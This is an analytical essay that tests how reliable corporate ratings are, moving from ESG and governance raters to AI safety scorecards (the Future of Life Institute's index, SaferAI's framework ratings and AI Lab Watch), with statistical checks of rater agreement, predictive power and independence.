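In the same paper, Daines and colleagues tried to reproduce each rating from more than 90 governance variables that they had bought or collected. These explained 49% of the variation in CGQ, 41% in GMI, 22% in TCL and 5% in AGR. AGR was the hardest to reproduce but had the best record of prediction, while CGQ was the easiest and had the worst. AGR's data were also public, but they came from published accounts and recorded a company's results more than its governance rules.

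CGQ's 2005 and 2006 scores for takeover defences had a correlation of only 0.25, against 0.94 for TCL's equivalent. Companies seldom change these defences, so Daines and colleagues suspected that ISS had changed its model. ISS also advised shareholders how to vote, and its advice was only weakly related to its own ratings.

Daines, Gow and Larcker (2010) concluded that commercial ratings do not predict governance-related outcomes well enough to support most of the raters' claims. According to Kellogg Insight's *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance* (2010), the raters first objected to the study's method, but in February 2010 ISS's owner, RiskMetrics, announced that it was dropping its CGQ rating. The replacement scored four areas separately and no longer gave extra credit to companies whose directors took ISS courses.

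The raters could reply that a better statistical model would show stronger results for their ratings. Daines and colleagues accept that this is possible and suggest that the raters publish the right model and regularly report how well their ratings perform in it. A publisher of AI scorecards could commit to doing the same before the outcomes are known.

### Environmental scores and later pollution

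Pollution is easier to check than governance, because US companies must report toxic emissions and regulators keep records of penalties. In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2008) used these records to test KLD's environmental ratings of 588 large US companies between 1991 and 2003. KLD was then the rater that academics studied most.

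KLD gave each company yes-or-no marks on seven "concerns" and seven "strengths". The concerns included substantial emissions and recent regulatory penalties, so they mostly recorded past problems. The strengths included good pollution prevention programmes and well-maintained plants, which should help predict future performance. Researchers commonly subtracted the number of concerns from the number of strengths to get a single score.

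Chatterji and colleagues first checked whether KLD's concerns accurately summarised companies' past records. They were fairly accurate for the biggest polluters. KLD had marked 81% of the 31 companies with the highest emissions as substantial emitters, and 68% of the 31 with the highest penalties as having regulatory problems. It was much worse at finding companies that polluted heavily for their size, marking only 53% of the 32 with the highest emissions per dollar of sales.

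The concerns also predicted problems two years ahead. Compared with similar companies in the same industry, a company with one more concern had nearly three times the emissions, 69% higher penalties, and a 16.6% chance of a major spill rather than 14.0%. Much of this was persistence, since companies that pollute a lot tend to keep doing so. After Chatterji and colleagues controlled for each company's earlier record, an extra concern was associated with 33% higher emissions and 50% higher penalties.

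Neither the total number of strengths nor the strength mark for pollution prevention had a significant relationship with later emissions, penalties or spills. Companies with the strength mark for beneficial products later had more emissions, penalties and spills than their peers. Companies with more strengths also tended to have more concerns, which makes the net score misleading, because a company with five of each gets the same score as a company with one of each.

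Chatterji and colleagues tested what KLD's work added by comparing several models of companies' later emissions, much as the residual test does for bank examiners. All the models included company size and industry. The model with KLD's 14 marks explained 74.5% of the variation in emissions, the model with the company's past emissions instead explained 83.1%, and the model with both explained 83.2%. The 0.1-point gain from adding KLD's marks to past emissions was statistically significant, so KLD may have known something that the emissions record did not show, but the gain was too small for investors to notice. Chatterji and colleagues inferred that KLD was not making the best use of public data. One likely reason is that it reduced detailed records to yes or no.

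The test covered only environmental harms at US sites, so it might have missed companies that were good at inventing cleaner products. KLD also did better on diversity and governance. *Effectiveness of the KLD Social Ratings as a Measure of Workforce Diversity* reports that its ratings predicted later performance on both, and that past performance did not entirely explain this.

A rating can also change the behaviour it describes. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports a study of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, which found that companies with favourable ratings went on to reduce their performance. If so, a strength could have been accurate when KLD awarded it and still have misled anyone who relied on it as a forecast.

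AI scorecards give a lot of credit for published safety frameworks, which resemble KLD's strengths more than its concerns. The KLD results are therefore a reason to expect less from that part of a grade than from the part based on what a company has already done.

### What raters disagree about

Berg and colleagues compared six ESG raters, including KLD, on 924 companies that all six had rated in 2014. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings, compared in a similar way, have a correlation of 0.99. The raters agreed most on the environment, with an average correlation of 0.53, and least on governance, with 0.30. A company in the top tenth for one rater could be below average for another.

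They traced these gaps to three sources. Raters may count different things (scope), score the same thing differently (measurement), or give it different importance (weight). In an invented example, two raters score a company on scales where the average company gets zero. Rater A considers only pollution and judges it by the company's environmental policy, which is excellent. Rater B judges pollution by the tonnes released and also counts lobbying.

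| | Pollution score | Weight | Lobbying score | Weight | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | +10 | 100% | not scored | – | +10 |
| Rater B | −5 | 60% | −10 | 40% | −7 |

The ratings are 17 points apart. To split the gap, I use a common pollution weight of 80%, halfway between the two ratings' weights.

- Scope is what lobbying contributes, since only B counts it: 0 − (−10 × 0.4) = 4 points.
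- Measurement is the gap in pollution scores at the common weight: (10 − (−5)) × 0.8 = 12 points.
- Weight is whatever remains, because each rater departs from the common weight: 10 × (1 − 0.8) − (−5) × (0.6 − 0.8) = 1 point.

If both raters adopted the common weight, the gap would only shrink from 17 points to 16.

Doing this for real ratings took more work because the six raters used 709 indicators with no common structure. Berg and colleagues sorted the indicators into 64 categories, such as water or product safety, and averaged each rater's indicators within a category. They then estimated the weights that best turned each rater's category scores into its overall rating. The weighted sums reproduced 79% to 99% of the variation in the ratings. This doesn't show that public data can predict ESG ratings, because the inputs were the raters' own scores.

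On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. MSCI and KLD offer a check on the method. MSCI had bought KLD, so the two probably used similar data, and measurement accounted for 17% of their disagreement and scope for 81%.

### Whether raters may fairly differ

Berg and colleagues accept that raters can reasonably choose different topics and weights because investors care about different things. In a later summary, Berg (2025) expects raters to keep disagreeing because ESG has no single measurable outcome. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising the ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate. They also argue that the scores, though noisy, contain a real signal, especially about share returns.

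This defence applies to scope and weight, which together make up 44% of the disagreement. It could also apply to part of the measurement share. One rater might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by court cases. Both choices are sensible, but the study counts the gap as measurement because the topic is the same. How much counts as measurement depends on how broad the categories are. The measurement share rose to 60% with only 26 categories, and if Berg and colleagues had matched only identical indicators, all the disagreement would have counted as scope. An alternative statistical method made scope as important as measurement, though weight remained minor.

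Plain facts are a better test of the defence that raters disagree because they hold different values, since they need no interpretation. Whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board is a matter of public record, yet the raters' scores for it had a correlation of only 0.59. Different values can't explain errors about that. The correlation was 0.92 for membership of the UN Global Compact, a public list of companies that have signed up to certain principles. On lobbying, two raters' scores were negatively correlated, so a company that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

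Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, which accounted for about 15% of the variation in category scores. They suggest that an analyst who covers a whole company may let a general impression influence every score. Some raters also refuse a good mark to any company that leaves a survey question blank, whatever it does in practice. A halo effect means that 60 category scores from one rater contain much less independent evidence than they appear to.

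Even if a rater's view of good conduct is unusual, as long as it is reasonable, its ratings should predict some outcome that follows from that view. ISS said that good governance increases shareholder value, but its CGQ rating did not predict higher profits or returns. KLD's mark for pollution prevention did not reliably predict less pollution. Because the raters chose these aims themselves, differing values don't explain the failures.

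### Living with the disagreement

*Fund Competition under Conflicting ESG Rating Methodologies* (2026) models investment funds that compete for good scores from raters who disagree. In the model, as the disagreement grows, a fund gains less from efforts that all the raters count and more from efforts that only one of them counts. By the same logic, an AI developer facing several very different scorecards would have a reason to pick its favourite and work on that one.

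A rater's updates can also change scores it has already reported, according to research cited in *Beyond Marginal Risk* (2026), which asks whether findings about ESG depend on which of MSCI's own scores a researcher uses. A rater that revises old scores after a scandal can appear to have predicted it. Regulators in several countries have begun to set rules for ESG raters. According to *Rate the Raters 2025* (2025), a survey by the consultancy ERM, these rules have raised expectations of transparency. To make AI scorecards testable later, the simplest useful rule would be for publishers to keep every grade as first issued, with its date and the score for each indicator.

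## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published its AI Safety Index four times since November 2024, and the past editions remain online. Each edition is dated and grades every company in six areas. The institute also publishes the evidence its reviewers read, so outsiders can check the index in more detail than most ESG ratings.

### From evidence to a grade

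For the July 2026 edition, the institute chose nine companies, mainly by how well their models ranked on Arena, a public leaderboard. At least one company had to come from each of North America, Europe and Asia. The staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons, and whether it lets outsiders test them.
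- Current harms (9) covers results on public safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, reported incidents and military work.
- Safety frameworks (4) covers the quality of the published framework, using indicators and evidence from SaferAI.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
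- Information sharing (10) covers voluntary disclosures, public statements about risk and positions on AI laws.

Most of the evidence came from company documents, research papers and news reports. On April 20 the institute also emailed each company a 35-question survey about matters that companies rarely make public. Sixteen of the questions were about whistleblowing. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3 and gave what it had collected to seven outside experts.

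Each expert reads the evidence for a domain and gives every company a single letter grade, rather than scoring each indicator. A short description of what an A, B, C, D or F means guides the grading, but the experts decide how much each indicator matters. Not every expert grades every domain. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and averages the experts' grades for each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores. Individual experts' grades are confidential.

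Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it has. If an expert weights the indicators within each domain equally, each governance indicator has 2.5 times the influence of each information-sharing indicator.

The table gives the nine overall scores alongside those from the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are Chinese, and Mistral is French.

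| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 grade | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | No |
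| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 | F | No |

Letter grades can make small changes in score look large. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03. The July edition also lists 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

### Whether another panel would agree

To measure how far the experts agree, an outsider would need a list of every grade, with the company, the domain and a code for the expert who gave it. The usual statistic is the intraclass correlation. It is the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between companies:

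reliability of one expert = V(companies) / (V(companies) + V(experts) + V(rest))

V stands for variance. V(experts) measures how much experts differ in harshness, and V(rest) covers everything else, such as one expert's unusually low opinion of one company. If the three variances were 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, a single expert's grades would have a reliability of 0.6. Averaging four experts divides the last two variances by four, which raises the reliability to 0.86.

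Readers cannot work out any of these quantities from the published averages. A domain score of 2.0 could come from four experts who all gave a C, or from two who gave an A and two who gave an F. The institute also does not say how many experts graded each domain. Its December 2025 method required at least three, but the July 2026 method has no such rule.

The experts sometimes treated the same evidence differently. In their comments on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

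Comparing editions gives indirect evidence of how reliable the scores are. For the eight companies in both, the December and July scores have a correlation of 0.96. But six of the seven July experts had also served on the December panel, and 35 of the 37 indicators were the same, so any shared bias probably carried over. Nearly all of the correlation also comes from the gap between the top three companies and the rest. Among the other five, it is only 0.14. Their December scores were within 0.19 of each other, and their order had changed a good deal by July. Some of the reordering may reflect real changes at the companies, but ranks below third place are weak evidence of how those companies compare.

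Z.ai placed fifth, 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud. If four experts graded a domain, one of them could have closed that gap by giving Alibaba Cloud a C+ there instead of a C. The institute could let readers judge such differences without naming anyone by calculating the intraclass correlation and publishing only the result.

### Benchmarks and incidents inside the grade

The grades can be checked against public safety benchmarks. Stanford University's HELM Safety combines five tests of how a model handles harmful requests, attempts to get round its safeguards, and questions that invite stereotyping. Among the eight companies with a HELM Safety result, the correlation between that result and the overall index score is 0.67. Meta's newest model had no result.

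This comparison supports the index less than it appears to, because the experts had the HELM results when they graded. HELM is one of four benchmark collections in the index's current harms domain, so the comparison suffers from criterion contamination. Comparing grades with past incidents has the same problem, because incidents have had their own indicator since the July 2026 edition.

Leaving out the current harms domain removes the direct overlap. The average of the other five domains, calculated from their letter grades, still has a correlation of about 0.63 with HELM. Its correlation is about 0.39 with AIR-Bench, another Stanford collection, which tests whether models refuse requests that break laws or company policies. The AIR-Bench correlation depends on one company, falling to 0.16 without Mistral.

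Even the 0.63 is not independent confirmation, because every expert received the complete file, and a good benchmark result could have improved an expert's opinion of the same company's governance. Berg and colleagues found this kind of halo effect in ESG ratings.

Because the institute publishes the file, outsiders can at least check the evidence for errors. Two entries look wrong:

- Google DeepMind's HELM average of 0.87 covers only four of the five tests. The file gives its model 0.00 on the fifth, a multiple-choice test of social bias. That is worse than guessing, so the cause is probably a formatting failure, but including it would lower the average to 0.70, close to Mistral's 0.67.
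- Under Alibaba Cloud, the file describes emergency drills and a tested way to withdraw a faulty model, and gives the company's survey response as the source. Alibaba Cloud did not answer the survey. The entry matches Z.ai's answers, so the experts may have given one company credit for a competitor's precautions.

### Predicting the score from one fact

All five companies that answered the survey scored higher than all four that did not. Those that answered averaged 1.83 and the others 0.58, which gives a very simple statistical rating model:

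predicted score = 0.58 + 1.25 × (1 if the company answered the survey, 0 if it did not)

The squared differences between the nine companies' scores and their average add up to 5.72, and the squared differences between their actual and predicted scores add up to 2.25. The model therefore accounts for 1 − 2.25/5.72, or about 61%, of the variation in scores.

There are 126 ways to choose five companies out of nine, so if answering the survey had nothing to do with the scores, the five that answered had a 1-in-126 chance of being exactly the top five. The same thing happened in December 2025, when the five that answered all scored higher than the three that did not, a 1-in-56 chance. The two results are not independent because most of the companies were the same.

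A stricter test is to fit the model on one edition and apply it to the next, as the FDIC does with its bank model. The December averages were 1.87 for companies that answered and 1.03 for the others. These averages, used as predictions for July, account for about 46% of the variation.

However, other yes-or-no facts in the institute's file fit as well or better. Two of those in the table concern the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models, and the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting scheme set up by the G7 countries.

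| Fact about the company | Companies | Average score with it | Average score without it | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 5 | 1.83 | 0.58 | 61% |
| Has published a safety framework | 5 | 1.78 | 0.64 | 51% |
| Listed in the Frontier Model Forum agreement | 4 | 2.07 | 0.64 | 79% |
| Filed a Hiroshima report | 3 | 2.32 | 0.75 | 85% |

The five companies with a safety framework are also the five with American owners, so nationality would account for the same 51%. With only nine companies, almost any fact that separates the largest American developers from the rest will fit well. The 61% shows that an outsider could have guessed much of the ranking without reading the evidence, but not that answering the survey raised any company's score.

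### Why companies that answer score higher

One explanation is that open companies really are safer. A company with a working whistleblower system has something to describe and staff who can do so. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, takes a similar view. He told the news site Axios that more than half of the companies now answer, and said "It shows that they care" (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*).

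The index also rewards openness directly, since answering the survey is one of the ten information-sharing indicators. If an expert weighted all ten equally and gave an A instead of an F for answering, the domain grade would rise by 0.4. Divided among six domains, that adds about 0.07 points to the overall score, a small part of the 1.25-point gap. Even if the whole information-sharing grade depended on the survey, an A instead of an F would add only 0.67 points to the overall score.

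The survey can also affect other domains, because the answers count as evidence. Meta's whistleblower policy is not public, for example, so the experts could judge its details only from the survey. If this kind of credit explained the gap, the gap should be widest in the domains that use the survey most. The averages below are calculated from the published letter grades and are approximate.

| Domain | Five that answered | Four that did not | Gap |
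|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.64 | 0.18 | 1.5 |
| Current harms | 1.82 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.88 | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.7 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.18 | 1.4 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.85 | 1.4 |

The gap is not widest in information sharing, and it is 1.2 in current harms, a domain that relies heavily on outside tests and news reports. This counts against the idea that the survey explains most of the difference. The gaps in every domain fit the view that open companies are safer, but a general good impression of the better-known companies would also produce them. The pattern also has exceptions within domains. Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer the survey, got a C- for current harms, while Meta, which did, got a D-.

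A third possibility is that the experts give low grades to companies that disclose little. Under dangerous-capability tests, the file has "Not mentioned" for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, and all three got an F for risk assessment. The Future of Life Institute admits that it is hard to tell a company that discloses little from one that does little. Marking a company down for silence can be reasonable, because a company with good test results has good reason to publish them. But the file also cites a Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval, and silence for that reason is not evidence about safety.

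Answering the institute's questions can also hurt a company. Z.ai told the institute that it had not commissioned any independent tests of its model before release. It received a score of 0.88, less than half the 1.83 that the simple model predicts. OpenAI said that outside testers had finished only after many of its own staff were using the model, and the institute criticised it for this.

Between editions, Meta started answering the survey and xAI stopped. Meta was the only company whose score rose, while xAI's fell by 0.52. This is not strong evidence that answering the survey affects scores, because DeepSeek answered neither time and its score fell by 0.55. Both xAI and DeepSeek dropped from a D to an F on governance and lost a full letter on information sharing. Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework and a long safety report on its new model, which could explain its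 rise.

Outsiders could measure how much the survey answers affect the grades by adapting the two-stage scoring proposed for software companies. The file marks which evidence came from the survey, so one new panel could grade the full file and another could grade it without the survey evidence.

### A rater that campaigns

The institute is not neutral. Axios notes that it has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of the experts on its panel share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Another, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement on the index's web page.

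Some of the indicators also favour the institute's positions. One is whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The institute issued the letter and said so when it added the indicator in December 2025, but the description in the July 2026 file leaves this out.

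Peng Zhang, the chief executive of Z.ai, is the only company leader who has signed the statement, although a few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have too. Like the survey, the statement could add about 0.07 points to the score given by an expert who weights the indicators equally. Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01, so Zhang's signature could be the only reason that every company that answered the survey finished above every company that didn't. The 61% would hardly change if Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud swapped places.

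Another indicator covers lobbying. The grade descriptions for information sharing list advocating stronger safety standards under A and undermining regulation under F. A company that opposed a bill because it was badly drafted could lose marks. Reasonable raters could disagree about scope here, as ESG raters do, and leave lobbying out.

The experts' views probably affect how harsh the grades are more than which company leads. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, and someone who thought such risks far-fetched might not grade that domain. Without it, Anthropic's score would be about 2.9, a B-, but the top three would be in the same order.

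The institute has several safeguards against its own influence. It leaves the grading to the panel, and it says it chose the experts for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Its staff use the same search methods for every company and prefer primary sources to press reports. The file explains Chinese AI law so the experts don't judge Chinese companies by the American custom of voluntary pledges. The institute also asks for corrections, which matters given errors like those above. These measures make it hard for the institute to change a grade, but it still chooses the experts, the companies, the indicators and the evidence.

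The AI Safety Index is fairly frank about its limitations. It cannot verify companies' claims, so it assumes their official reports are true. It has too little information to judge some important matters, such as how well companies protect their models from theft, and it may undervalue a good safety culture because that is hard to observe. It describes benchmark results as a minimum standard that misses many real harms. It also acknowledges that the experts' backgrounds shape their judgments, and that letting them choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent.

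Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run and modify a model. Mistral says that publishing weights lets its customers add the safety controls they need. The objection has some merit, because one indicator treats the release of weights as a loss of protection, and benchmarks don't measure controls that a customer adds later. But the index also gives credit for published weights under privacy, because customers can run the model on their own computers. DeepSeek and Z.ai also publish the weights of their best models, and both did better than Mistral on all four benchmark collections. Mistral got an F for safety frameworks because it had not published one by June 2026, despite signing an international commitment in 2024 to do so.

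## SaferAI's framework ratings and how far AI scorecards agree

The Future of Life Institute's experts judge safety frameworks as one of six domains. SaferAI, the nonprofit that supplies the institute with indicators for that domain, rates only frameworks. Each of its scores depends only on a public document, so an outsider can check the score against that document line by line. For the same reason, a high score shows that a company has promised a lot, but not that it has kept those promises.

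### From a policy document to a percentage

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rates the twelve that did. Six other signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had broken that promise by not publishing one, so they have no score.

SaferAI compares each framework with 65 criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

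- Risk identification covers how a company finds risks, including new ones, and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept, and whether it sets measurable thresholds that trigger action.
- Risk treatment covers security, safeguards against misuse, and checks that these work.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the results.

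SaferAI uses a checklist to score companies on each criterion, giving 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Companies score higher for saying they "will" do something than for saying they "may consider" it. On outside audits, xAI got 10% for mentioning that it might involve external experts, while Anthropic got 75% for promising a review about once a year. Anthropic lost marks because the reviewers would check whether it had followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

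SaferAI scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, giving 780 scores. For each score, it published the relevant quotes, its reasoning and a suggested improvement, which together run to more than 100,000 words. Anyone who thinks a score is wrong can point to the sentence they dispute, which is impossible with the Future of Life Institute's confidential grades.

One researcher gave the initial scores for the first three dimensions, and another scored governance. Two more reviewed all the scores for consistency, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This is weaker evidence of reliability than the separate scoring behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index, because reviewers who can see an existing score may stay close to it, and the final scores don't show how often the team disagreed at the start. If the governance researcher scored more generously than the first, companies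 with strong governance sections gained from it, unless the reviewers noticed.

### The scores

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
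| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The median score among the twelve companies is 18%. The scores are low partly because SaferAI deliberately set a high standard, that of industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades. But a company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would get 54%, so much of the gap comes from companies not adopting what a competitor has already put in writing. None of the twelve promises to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, and nine scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified.

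Small differences in these scores mean very little. The four dimension scores put Anthropic about one point ahead of OpenAI, and Meta about three-quarters of a point ahead of Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a sheet of indicators with the same structure as SaferAI's, gives the weights for part of the rubric. Coverage of known risks is half of a group of criteria worth 40% of its dimension, so it counts for 5% of the total. Raising the trailing company in either pair from 25% to 50% on that criterion alone would add 1.25 points to its overall score, enough to reverse the order.

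The scores also go out of date quickly. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The table shows the scores before that update.

### Measuring the agreement

SaferAI rated twelve companies and the Future of Life Institute rated nine, but only five appear on both lists. AI Lab Watch, a website run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, also covers those five. It scores companies on their safety work in seven weighted categories, such as testing for dangerous abilities and publishing safety research. Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025, but the scores here are from July 2025 (AI Lab Watch, 2025). The December 2025 grades are from the institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025). Ranks among the five are in brackets.

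| Company | SaferAI | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1) | 2.67 (1) | 2.66 (1) | 27% (1) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2) | 2.31 (2) | 2.28 (2) | 17% (3) |
| Meta | 21% (3) | 1.10 (5) | 1.32 (4) | 5% (4) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4) | 2.08 (3) | 2.01 (3) | 21% (2) |
| xAI | 16% (5) | 1.17 (4) | 0.65 (5) | 3% (5) |

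These raters use different scales, so it makes sense to compare the order of the companies and ignore the size of the gaps. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. SaferAI's order and the institute's July 2026 order are the same except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. Each has d = 1, so the squared differences add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

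A correlation of 0.90 is less impressive when it covers only five companies. Five companies can be ranked in 120 orders. One matches the institute's order exactly and four differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, so 5 of the 120 give a correlation of 0.90 or more. Another five give −0.90 or less. Two unrelated rankings would be this strongly related, in one direction or the other, 10 times in 120, or about 8% of the time, which misses the conventional 5% threshold. A researcher who had decided in advance to look only for agreement could halve the figure to 4% and call the result significant, so its significance depends on that choice.

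With five companies, the correlation is significant in a two-sided test only if the two rankings match perfectly or are exactly reversed. With nine, a correlation of about 0.70 would be enough. The institute could reach nine by grading four more companies from SaferAI's list, such as Microsoft and Amazon. This would be better than giving the institute's other four companies a SaferAI score of zero because they have published no framework. Scoring them zero produces a correlation of about 0.85, which is clearly significant, but most of it comes from the fact that some companies have a framework and others don't.

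A one-step change on one criterion could also change the correlation. It would be 1.00 if Google DeepMind had scored slightly above Meta in SaferAI's ratings, and 0.80 if OpenAI had scored slightly above Anthropic.

SaferAI scored documents from 2025, while the institute's July 2026 grades rest on evidence collected up to June 2026, by which time Anthropic and Meta had both published new frameworks. The December 2025 edition is closer in time to SaferAI's scores but agrees with them less. It ranked xAI fourth of the five companies and Meta last, which gives a correlation of 0.70. Unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 23% of the time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) ranked the five companies in the same order as the December edition, so two of the three editions give 0.70. SaferAI's scores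 agree better with evidence collected further from them in time, which is a reason to suspect that the 0.90 correlation with the July 2026 grades is partly luck.

AI Lab Watch's ranking correlates at 0.70 with SaferAI's and at 0.80 with the institute's from the same month. All three raters put Anthropic first, and none puts Meta or xAI in the top two. With only five companies, the comparison can't establish much beyond that.

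### Google DeepMind and Meta

The scorecards disagree most about how Google DeepMind compares with Meta. AI Lab Watch's final version gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI rated Meta slightly higher.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind scored about 16.5 points higher than Meta on AI Lab Watch, and two categories produced about 70% of that gap. Risk assessment, weighted at 27%, contributed 7.6 points because Google DeepMind scored 29% and Meta scored 1%. Safety research, weighted at 14%, contributed another 3.9 points, with scores of 56% and 28%. Both categories reward work that a company has done, which SaferAI counts only if the company's framework commits it to that work.

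Meta's framework does well on SaferAI's test because it describes concrete scenarios in which its models could cause a catastrophe and makes more detailed commitments to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". SaferAI concludes that the scorecards complement each other because they measure different things. In the terms used for ESG ratings, this is a difference in scope.

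This explanation works for AI Lab Watch, but less well for the Future of Life Institute, whose frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators, so scope should hardly differ. Yet in December 2025 the institute's expert panel gave Google DeepMind a C+, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI, and Meta a D+, while SaferAI scored Google DeepMind 13 points below OpenAI and level with Meta. Either the two groups read the same kind of text very differently, or the experts' respect for Google DeepMind's research raised the grade they gave its framework. By July 2026 the panel had moved somewhat closer to SaferAI's ratings, giving Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-.

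Stein-Perlman is unusually candid that AI Lab Watch's exact scores deserve little weight. The site warns readers that the scores and weights are "largely judgment calls" and that its author endorses the words more than the numbers. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced the redesigned site, Stein-Perlman admitted to not feeling great about the numbers but thought them much better than nothing. One reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant. SaferAI can answer that question more easily, since 100% means meeting every criterion on a published list, but it also had to use judgment in choosing the criteria and weights.

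### Raters who read each other's work

The three scorecards are also not fully independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and the evidence behind SaferAI's ratings. For existential safety, it built on AI Lab Watch's list of the companies' technical safety research.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 indicator sheet also listed a percentage for each company on criteria numbered like SaferAI's, including 33% for Meta and 17% for Google DeepMind on risk identification. If the experts read those percentages before they graded, the scorecards shared judgments as well as evidence.

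One simple check is to remove the shared domains. Without safety frameworks, the institute's July 2026 letter grades average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 1.9 for Google DeepMind, 0.9 for Meta and 0.3 for xAI. The order stays the same, even if existential safety is removed too. This is mildly reassuring because it shows that the borrowed material did not produce the 0.90 by simple arithmetic, but it doesn't rule out a halo effect.

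A harder problem remains even if raters never exchange a file, because they all read the same public documents. Suppose that each rater's score is the company's true quality, plus an error that all the raters share, plus an error of the rater's own. The correlation between any two raters is then:

correlation = (V(quality) + V(shared error)) / (V(quality) + V(shared error) + V(own error))

If quality accounts for 0.9 of the variance in each rater's scores and the rater's own error for 0.1, the correlation between two raters' scores is 0.9. The correlation is also 0.9 if quality accounts for only 0.3, error the raters share for 0.6 and each rater's own error for 0.1. Agreement can therefore show that raters are not scoring at random, but it cannot show whether they are measuring quality or making the same mistake.

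### The framework SaferAI helped to write

G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, came third in SaferAI's ratings, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI helped write G42's framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* discloses this in two footnotes, one on the list of companies and one on the results, but readers who see only the ranking will miss it.

G42 ranks where it does because of its governance score, which was 38% against a median of 20%. On the other three dimensions alone, it would be fifth, behind OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. It got 90% for having a management committee on AI risk, and no other company got more than 25% for that. One innocent explanation is that SaferAI gave good advice and G42 took it, but an adviser who knows the rubric can also help a company write the sentences that earn marks.

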